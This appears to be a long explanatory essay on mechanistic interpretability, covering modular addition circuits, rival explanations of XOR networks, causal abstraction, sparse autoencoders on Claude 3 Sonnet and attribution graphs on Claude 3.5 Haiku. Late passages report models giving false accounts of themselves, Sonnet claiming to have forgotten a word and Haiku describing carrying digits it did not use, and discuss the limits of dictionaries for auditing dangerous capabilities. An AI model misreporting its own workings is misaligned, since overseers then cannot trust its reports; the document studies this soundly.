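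| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 231.4° | 0.901 | 1 | 0.901 |
| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 |
| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.223 | 1 | 0.223 |

The two directions are exactly opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and these lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, and it must treat the two halves of a line alike. It can do this with absolute values, which ignore the sign of a number. These are easy for a network to compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is approximately

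|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. For 3 + 6, the right answer scores only 0.08 higher than the next best, compared with 0.38 in the clock. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got only 32.8 percent of sums right.

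Both kinds of network can get every sum right, so their answers don't show which algorithm they use. According to the formulas, though, the right answer's score should depend on the difference between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues took the variation in this score among sums with the same difference and divided it by the variation among all sums. This ratio would be 0 for an ideal pizza network, and it was 0.17 and 0.85 for their two main networks.

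They also measured how the scores change when the vector for a or b changes slightly. A pizza network starts by adding the two vectors, so the same small change to either should have the same effect. In a clock network, which multiplies, the effect of changing a depends on b. The similarity between the two effects was 99 percent in the first network and 33 percent in the second. These tests are good evidence that the algorithms differ, because they follow from the formulas and don't depend on what a person finds readable.

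The two main networks had the same task and training method but slightly different architectures. The clock network had ordinary attention, which can multiply, while the pizza network's attention was fixed. When Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a larger share. Many networks used neither algorithm. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent of those with one layer had their numbers clearly on circles, as did fewer than 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

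An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that gives the same answers, even if they share part of their structure. So although the three NETtalk networks group sounds in similar ways, they may read words by different steps.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

A single network can also have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. XOR is a simple operation whose result is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This hand-built network computes it:

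h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1)

output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We can read h₁ as "at least one input is on" and h₂ as "both are on", so that the output means "at least one, but not both". The swapped labels also fit every row if we count h₁ as on only when it reaches 2 and h₂ as on from 1 upwards.

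An interchange intervention can decide between the two readings. It takes an activation from a run on one input and puts it into a run on another. Suppose we put h₂ = 1 from the second row into the first. If h₂ meant "at least one", the output should become 1. Instead it becomes −2, which is nearer to 0 than to 1, so the second reading fails. The first reading passes every such test if we count any output above 0.5 as a 1.

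Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often such evidence leaves only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and searched it for every circuit that could do the task on its own. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

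The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of matches under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match under intervention, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These counts overstate the problem, because they treat two circuits that differ by one unimportant unit as separate explanations. The number of explanations also fell when a network was trained on up to four logic gates at once, so spare capacity is probably part of the cause. The main finding still holds, though, because two different algorithms passed the same intervention test in one network.

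Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different things and make the same predictions. People who only want predictions may not care which explanation is true, but it matters more to those who want to know what a network will do on untested inputs, because two explanations can agree on every tested input and differ on others.

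Stricter tests can rule out some of the rival explanations. Clock and pizza are easy to tell apart because their formulas predict the size of every score, while the XOR tests check only whether the output is nearer to 0 or 1. In the hand-built network, putting h₁ = 2 into the run where one input is on raises the output from 1 to 4. By the first reading, h₁ means "at least one" in both runs, so the output should not have changed. If we compared the actual numbers, we would reject even the reading that passed.

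Something similar happens in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. It argues that a large network has so many possible circuits that some must add up to nearly the same result. If four parts add 4, 3, 2 and 1 toward an answer, and a total of 5 is enough to produce it, then the first and last parts are enough together, and so are the middle two. Either pair looks like the circuit.

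Results from real models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that structurally different circuits did the same job in Pythia models, which are open language models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. This is fairly harmless, since the circuits may be different views of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on a single published circuit, because another reasonable analyst might have found one that behaves differently. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three model families. It found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

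### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions belong to a theory called causal abstraction. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if replacing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as replacing the matching part of the network. The matching part need not be a set of units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that had to determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could find no set of units that held the results for the two pairs, but they found them after rotating the layer. In the earlier example with birds and swimmers, reversing the rotation would likewise make each unit stand for one property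 again.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if mappings can be of any complexity, and not just rotations, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, in each layer, every possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations. A flexible enough mapping can then work out the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network give that answer, so the mapping itself performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

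Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly under intervention, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

The usual reply is to restrict the mappings. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of mappings. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much the linear maps may stretch the activations. The experiment of Sutter and colleagues gives the linear restriction some support, because linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. However, Sutter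 and colleagues could not justify the restriction formally, and it might miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Some small networks store sequences this way, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model as of 2025.

The modular addition network shows that the effect of allowing only linear mappings also depends on the choice of variable. The cosine and sine of the sum each lie along a direction in the network's activations. The sum itself runs around a circle, so the activation along any single direction doesn't increase steadily as the sum goes from 0 to 112. A linear mapping would therefore find the cosine of the sum but miss the sum itself.

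Testing the mapping on new inputs is a better safeguard, because we don't need to know in advance how a network stores information. When Sutter and colleagues trained their complicated mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, as we would expect if it had memorised its examples.

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses the subject's grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are", and that also records the subject's gender without using it. Suppose the activations are a pair of numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second is −0.5 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" whenever this second number is positive. "Man" is then (−1, −0.5) and "woman" is (1, −0.5), so the model writes "is" for both.

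We can now replace the part of the "man" vector that lies along the diagonal halfway between the two axes with the corresponding part of the "woman" vector. This adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". The intervention itself created the connection that makes gender seem to control the verb. We can see the mistake in this example because the model still writes "is" after "the woman" when we don't intervene. The mistake would be harder to notice if the false variable also predicted the model's ordinary outputs. The paper reports such parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

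A correct explanation must therefore pass intervention tests, but passing them does not prove an explanation correct. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm does not show where the network represents each variable. The evidence for the clock is stronger than a high score on one such test because it also includes the weights and formulas for individual units.

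### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit because their networks were tiny. The 512 feed-forward units of the modular addition network have 2⁵¹² subsets, a number with 155 digits. A cleverer search might not need to check them all. But Méloux and colleagues cite mathematical work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, including *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), for the conclusion that questions about a network's inner workings are intrinsically hard to compute, and they suggest that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

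These results usually concern the worst case. They imply that, under standard assumptions, no method can quickly answer the question for every possible network, but not that the networks people train are among the hard ones. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also hard in the worst case, but delivery companies plan good routes every day. Similarly, a circuit can be useful without being the smallest possible.

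People can also find explanations without searching through subsets. Nanda and colleagues noticed a pattern, guessed the algorithm and checked it, which took a lot of manual work. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster, automatic method, whose computation grows with roughly the square of the number of places it examines in the model, rather than exponentially. If the general problem is hard, such a method cannot find the smallest circuit in every network, though it may often find a good one. Finding one faithful circuit also does not show that there are no others.

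## Claude 3 Sonnet: a dictionary of features and what it leaves out

Language models have no known counterpart to the Fourier transform that helped explain modular addition. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a second network to find the meaningful parts of the activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024.

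The second network is a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector with a few directions from its dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature, even if superposition makes the features overlap in the model. They often call these directions features too, but each is only a candidate feature until someone has tested whether the model represents and uses it.

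### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each entry is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results (along with a constant vector, which we can leave out here):

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts both layers to minimise the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

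The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that rises with the total activation of the entries. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise lower it by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

We can try this on the earlier layer with one unit for birds and one for swimmers. Suppose the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), and the encoder computes

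f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.1)

f₃ = ReLU(1.314x₁ + 1.314x₂ − 1.314)

With λ = 0.2, the results are:

| Animal | Activations | Active entry | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparrow | (1, 0) | f₁ = 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Dolphin | (0, 1) | f₂ = 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
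| Penguin | (1, 1) | f₃ = 1.314 | (0.929, 0.929) | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The reconstructions are all slightly too small. An activation of 1 would reproduce the sparrow perfectly but give a loss of 0.20, so training settles on 0.9, where the loss is lower. Templeton and colleagues believe that this effect, known as shrinkage, significantly harmed their dictionaries.

A more serious problem is that the entry that looks like "bird" is inactive for a penguin, even though the layer's bird unit is on. The first two entries could together describe the penguin as a bird and a swimmer, but with activations of 0.9 each the loss would be 0.38. With a separate penguin entry the loss is only 0.27, so training favours the separate entry.

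### What the dictionaries for Sonnet contain

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Sonnet's residual stream, halfway through the model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Many entries in the two larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text. In the largest, 65 percent were dead, which left about 12 million working entries. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time.

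One entry is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages. It is also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another entry is active on errors in code, such as division by zero or the variable name "right" misspelt as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme. It is not active on the same misspelling in ordinary English. A third is active on functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function.

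To test these interpretations, the researchers steered the model by holding an entry's activation at a chosen value. Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge entry was held at ten times its normal maximum. Raising the code-error entry made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code, while setting it to a strongly negative value made Sonnet give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. When the addition entry was raised, Sonnet answered 3 when asked for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns a sum.

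This is good evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose them from texts where the entries were active and then intervened on texts where the entries were inactive. However, the model never activates an entry at ten times its normal maximum by itself, so the effects of this kind of steering may differ from what the direction usually does.

Ablation, which sets an active entry to zero, stays closer to normal use. The researchers asked Sonnet to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active entry in turn. The five entries with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles entries had little effect. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat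 cherry-picked. It also shows that looking only for the most active entries can miss important ones, since the California entry ranked only 97th by activation.

They also compared entries with the model's own units. For 82 percent of the entries they sampled, no unit in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry. Randomly chosen entries were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen units. Cammarata's 2026 audit of units used better tools, so the comparison might show a smaller difference today.

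### The missing entries

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had an entry depended mainly on how often it came up in the training text. Chemical elements that came up frequently almost always had one, but many of the rarely mentioned elements did not. From this pattern, the researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion pieces of text would need a dictionary with around a billion working entries.

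The researchers thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, even for the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. They also had no estimate of how many features there are.

A dictionary can capture a concept without having a separate entry for it. For example, if one entry represents large cities that are not capitals and another represents places in New York State, the two together identify New York City. The lack of a separate entry doesn't necessarily leave a gap in the reconstruction, but a person who searches the labels for "New York City" will still find nothing.

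The autoencoders explained at least 65 percent of the variance in Sonnet's activations. This figure compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their average. (For the three-entry dictionary above, it would be 98.5 percent.) An autoencoder can explain most of the variance while recovering few of the features, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some features much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. TopK keeps a fixed number of entries active on each input instead of using a penalty.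 When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 percent of them.

### The unexplained remainder

If the remaining variance came only from missing entries, a larger dictionary would eventually account for it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using open models from Google and Meta with up to nine billion weights. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activations and studied the resulting error vector.

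Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error vector from the original activations with a single table of weights. If a dictionary has no entry for swimmers, its error for the dolphin is (0, 1), and a table that keeps the second number and replaces the first with 0 predicts this exactly. Missing entries of this simple kind should therefore leave a linearly predictable error. They fitted the tables on 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on 97,000 others. The tables predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary.

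The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active entries was the same. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its entries were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The model does use the unpredictable part, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

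So larger dictionaries of the same kind are unlikely to explain everything. It is less clear what the unpredictable part consists of. Allowing more entries to be active at once reduced it, which suggests that some of it comes from requiring descriptions to be sparse. But a description with many more active entries is harder for a person to use.

Errors are also unevenly spread. Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly did badly on the same pieces of text as small ones. Someone who switches to a larger dictionary to check a model may therefore still miss the same things.

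### Entries that change with the size of the dictionary

The smallest dictionary for Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had entries about earthquakes that had no counterpart in that part of the smallest one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether such changes bring dictionaries closer to one correct list of features. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

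An entry from a larger dictionary carries new information if adding it to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, and repeats information already there if adding it raises the error. In the dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 were unlike anything in the one with 768, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete as well as less detailed.

Some of the other entries in a larger dictionary were finer versions of an older entry, but others combined several older entries. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Six entries are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but then every blue square activates two of them. With nine entries, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours nine entries, just as it favoured the separate penguin entry.

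To see whether this happens in practice, they trained another autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. They also gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the right entry out of five. The model picked correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 entries, while random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

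The parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully make up the "Einstein" direction. The study also covered only two fairly small models and no dictionary near the size of Sonnet's. But it gives good reason to doubt that a larger dictionary will come closer to a unique list of basic features. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

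### Entries that change with the random seed

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries of each pair one to one to make the matched directions as similar as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

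The dictionaries shared 42 percent of their 32,768 entries for a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, but only 30 percent of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, and about 35 percent of the entries in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched entries were readable. For example, one run had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another run had no similar entry.

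These percentages may not apply to Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, an older design that Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 using the older design had found more than 90 percent of entries shared, though with smaller dictionaries. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Sonnet's largest dictionary had 256 times as many entries as the Llama dictionary.

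Longer training increased the overlap, but it may not be enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that more data brings limited gains and that dictionaries can perform similarly without containing the same features.

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the list of features the model uses. Two maps of a city can both be accurate even if one shows bus routes and the other shows school districts. Similarly, a feature missing from a dictionary may still exist in the model.

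### Readable entries in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it should be a poor source of interpretable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of them with randomised weights. A language model described 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the entry.

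In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Scores dropped to about chance only in a control condition that gave every occurrence of a word a new random input vector. This helps explain the similar scores, because an ordinary random network always receives the same vector for a given word, and its layers preserve enough of the difference from other words for an autoencoder to find it. For example, one entry from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", and an entry like that is easy to describe correctly.

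A good average score therefore does not show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find that the number of different words activating each entry increased in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones, and they do not claim that dictionaries of trained models are worthless. The bridge entry in Sonnet also does more than detect a word. It responds to the bridge's English name, its Japanese name and a photograph of it, which a random network has no way of connecting.

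Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one of their baselines, each direction could move during training only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The baselines did nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries on three standard tests:

| Test | Partly random dictionaries | Trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
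| Finding single entries that detect a known concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A similarity limit of 0.8 still leaves room for learning, because a direction can obey it and reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, since Korznikov and colleagues also tested stricter baselines that froze the encoder or decoder directions completely. They offer the baselines as a routine check for new autoencoders. This 2026 work improves how researchers test dictionaries, but not the dictionaries themselves.

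### Practical tests and unexpected discoveries

If a dictionary captures the concepts a model uses, a detector built on its entries might handle new kinds of input better than one built on raw activations. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations did very well. Probes on a few dictionary entries did not generalise better, and usually did worse. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which dictionaries disappointed on practical tasks.

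The penguin example shows how this can happen. Suppose we train two bird detectors on sparrows, dolphins and horses. A simple probe can learn to check whether the first unit is above 0.5, and a probe on the dictionary can learn to check whether the first entry is active. Both classify the training animals correctly. The simple probe also gets a penguin right, but the dictionary probe fails because a penguin activates only the third entry, which was never active in training. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar case from language models, in which an entry for the word "lion" can keep a general entry for words starting with L from becoming active.

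These results are evidence against using dictionaries to detect something that people can already define and label. Templeton and colleagues had argued for a different use. Because an autoencoder needs no labels, it may find things that nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind researchers still considered dictionaries useful for this.

In one of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, although a model of this kind cannot forget a word that is still in its input. A dictionary entry for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised this entry to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The researchers would not have thought to train a probe for inner conflict in advance.

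The paper also cites research on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features such as "black has a piece here", but the network recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. A sparse autoencoder would not have started from the wrong assumption, but it might still have missed the right features. In another report the paper cites, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features.

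When Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find dictionary entries, they could not interpret the probes' directions and usually could not steer the model with them. This is compatible with the DeepMind result, because a probe needs enough labelled examples, and researchers can collect these only after deciding what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues take the same view in a 2025 paper that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. In its title, they recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones.

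### What one can conclude from a search

A partial dictionary is enough to show that a feature exists, provided that its entry is active on the right texts and changing the entry changes the model's behaviour as expected. This holds even if many other entries are missing or another training run would not have found the same one. Knowing that a feature exists may still be little help in predicting how the model will act. Templeton and colleagues found entries related to deception, for instance, but they stress that a model can represent lying without actually lying.

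Failing to find an entry is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having a feature for some dangerous concept, and the dictionary would contain an entry for 60 percent of such features, as it did for the London boroughs. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the feature exists falls to 29 percent. For rare concepts, the dictionary might contain only 10 percent of the features, and the chance would then fall only to 47 percent. Repeating the search with other dictionaries helps only if they have different gaps, and rare features are likely to be missing from all of them.

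This matters because researchers hope to use dictionaries partly to show that a model will not do certain things. Templeton and colleagues, for example, would like to be able to test the claim that suppressing certain features provides high assurance that Claude will not give useful advice on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An experiment could show that suppressing the known features stops the model from giving such advice on the prompts tested. But to rule it out on other prompts, researchers would have to know that the model could not produce the same advice using features missing from the dictionary, or using the part of its activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

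## Claude models: reading the steps before an answer

A dictionary entry can show that a model represents Texas, but not how that representation contributes to an answer. Since 2025, Anthropic researchers have published several methods for following the steps between a question and an answer in the company's Claude models.

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They drew attribution graphs, a technique from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active on one prompt, with arrows for how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. The researchers make one in five steps:

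1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers from a few active features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a layer's output instead of reproducing its own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
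2. They run the original model on a prompt and save its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text takes from earlier ones.
3. They build a replacement model for that prompt. It has transcoder features in place of the feed-forward units, keeps the saved attention patterns fixed, and includes error terms for whatever the features get wrong.
4. They compute how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the answer.
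5. They delete the features and arrows that hardly affect the answer, then group features with related meanings by hand.

If a feed-forward layer adds 10 in some direction and the features account for only 8, the remaining 2 is an error term that nobody can interpret. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a feature add up. For example, if a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital", 1 directly from "Dallas" and 1 from error terms, the graph has four arrows of those sizes, and a seventh of the input is unexplained.

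The error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. A more informative comparison completely replaces a model's activations with transcoder reconstructions. Barez and colleagues report that the model's most likely next piece of text then stays the same on only about half of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervening on that model.

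### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contains the two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features for saying a capital. The Texas features and the features for saying a capital then both activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has arrows leading directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

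The researchers then changed groups of features in the original model:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a completion that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

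For the last test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered with California's capital rather than "California", so the later steps must have used the new state in the same way as the old one. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, which suggests that this route works less well for such places.

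Some of the other effects are weaker evidence than they look. The method holds activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer. Even the swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much came straight from Dallas, because, as with edited facts, a strong enough intervention in one place can outweigh everything else.

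### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers in two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and it leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

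If the model picked the number nearest its estimate that had the right last digit, the estimate would have to be within 5 of the true sum for the answer to be correct. If the true sum were 95, an estimate of 89 would give 85, because 85 is closer to 89 than 95 is. Wrong answers would then tend to have the right last digit and be off by 10.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They also traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the reply didn't match the features because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process of adjusting weights to get sums right. A model's account of its own steps can therefore be false even when it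 explains well how to do the task.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The new last digit, 8, is the one expected from the feature's label, even though that label was based on a quite different text.

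### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they stress that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples therefore show that such steps exist in the model, but not how common they are.

In the study of rhyming poems, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a second line that ended naturally in "habit". They also added features for a chosen final word in 25 random poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the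 poems they looked at. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

Attention is the largest known gap. The graph shows what information moves from one position to another, but takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to those positions. For example, when Haiku was asked for the opposite of the French word "petit", the step from "opposite" to "large" seemed to work by changing which positions the attention heads attended to, so the graph missed it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe later replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

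### A character count on a curve

The features in these examples are mostly on or off, but some intermediate results are quantities. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explained one that Haiku uses to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose each line holds 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. It can't see the page, so it has to work this out from a sequence of numbered pieces of text.

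The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave high probability to line breaks in the right places. The researchers averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 average vectors lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance.

No single unit or direction holds the count, even though a linear probe could predict it with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The model represents the counts along a curve, which is like a spiral staircase in that someone's height tells us how many steps they have climbed, even though the steps also go round. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve is a good compromise, because giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would be wasteful and a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

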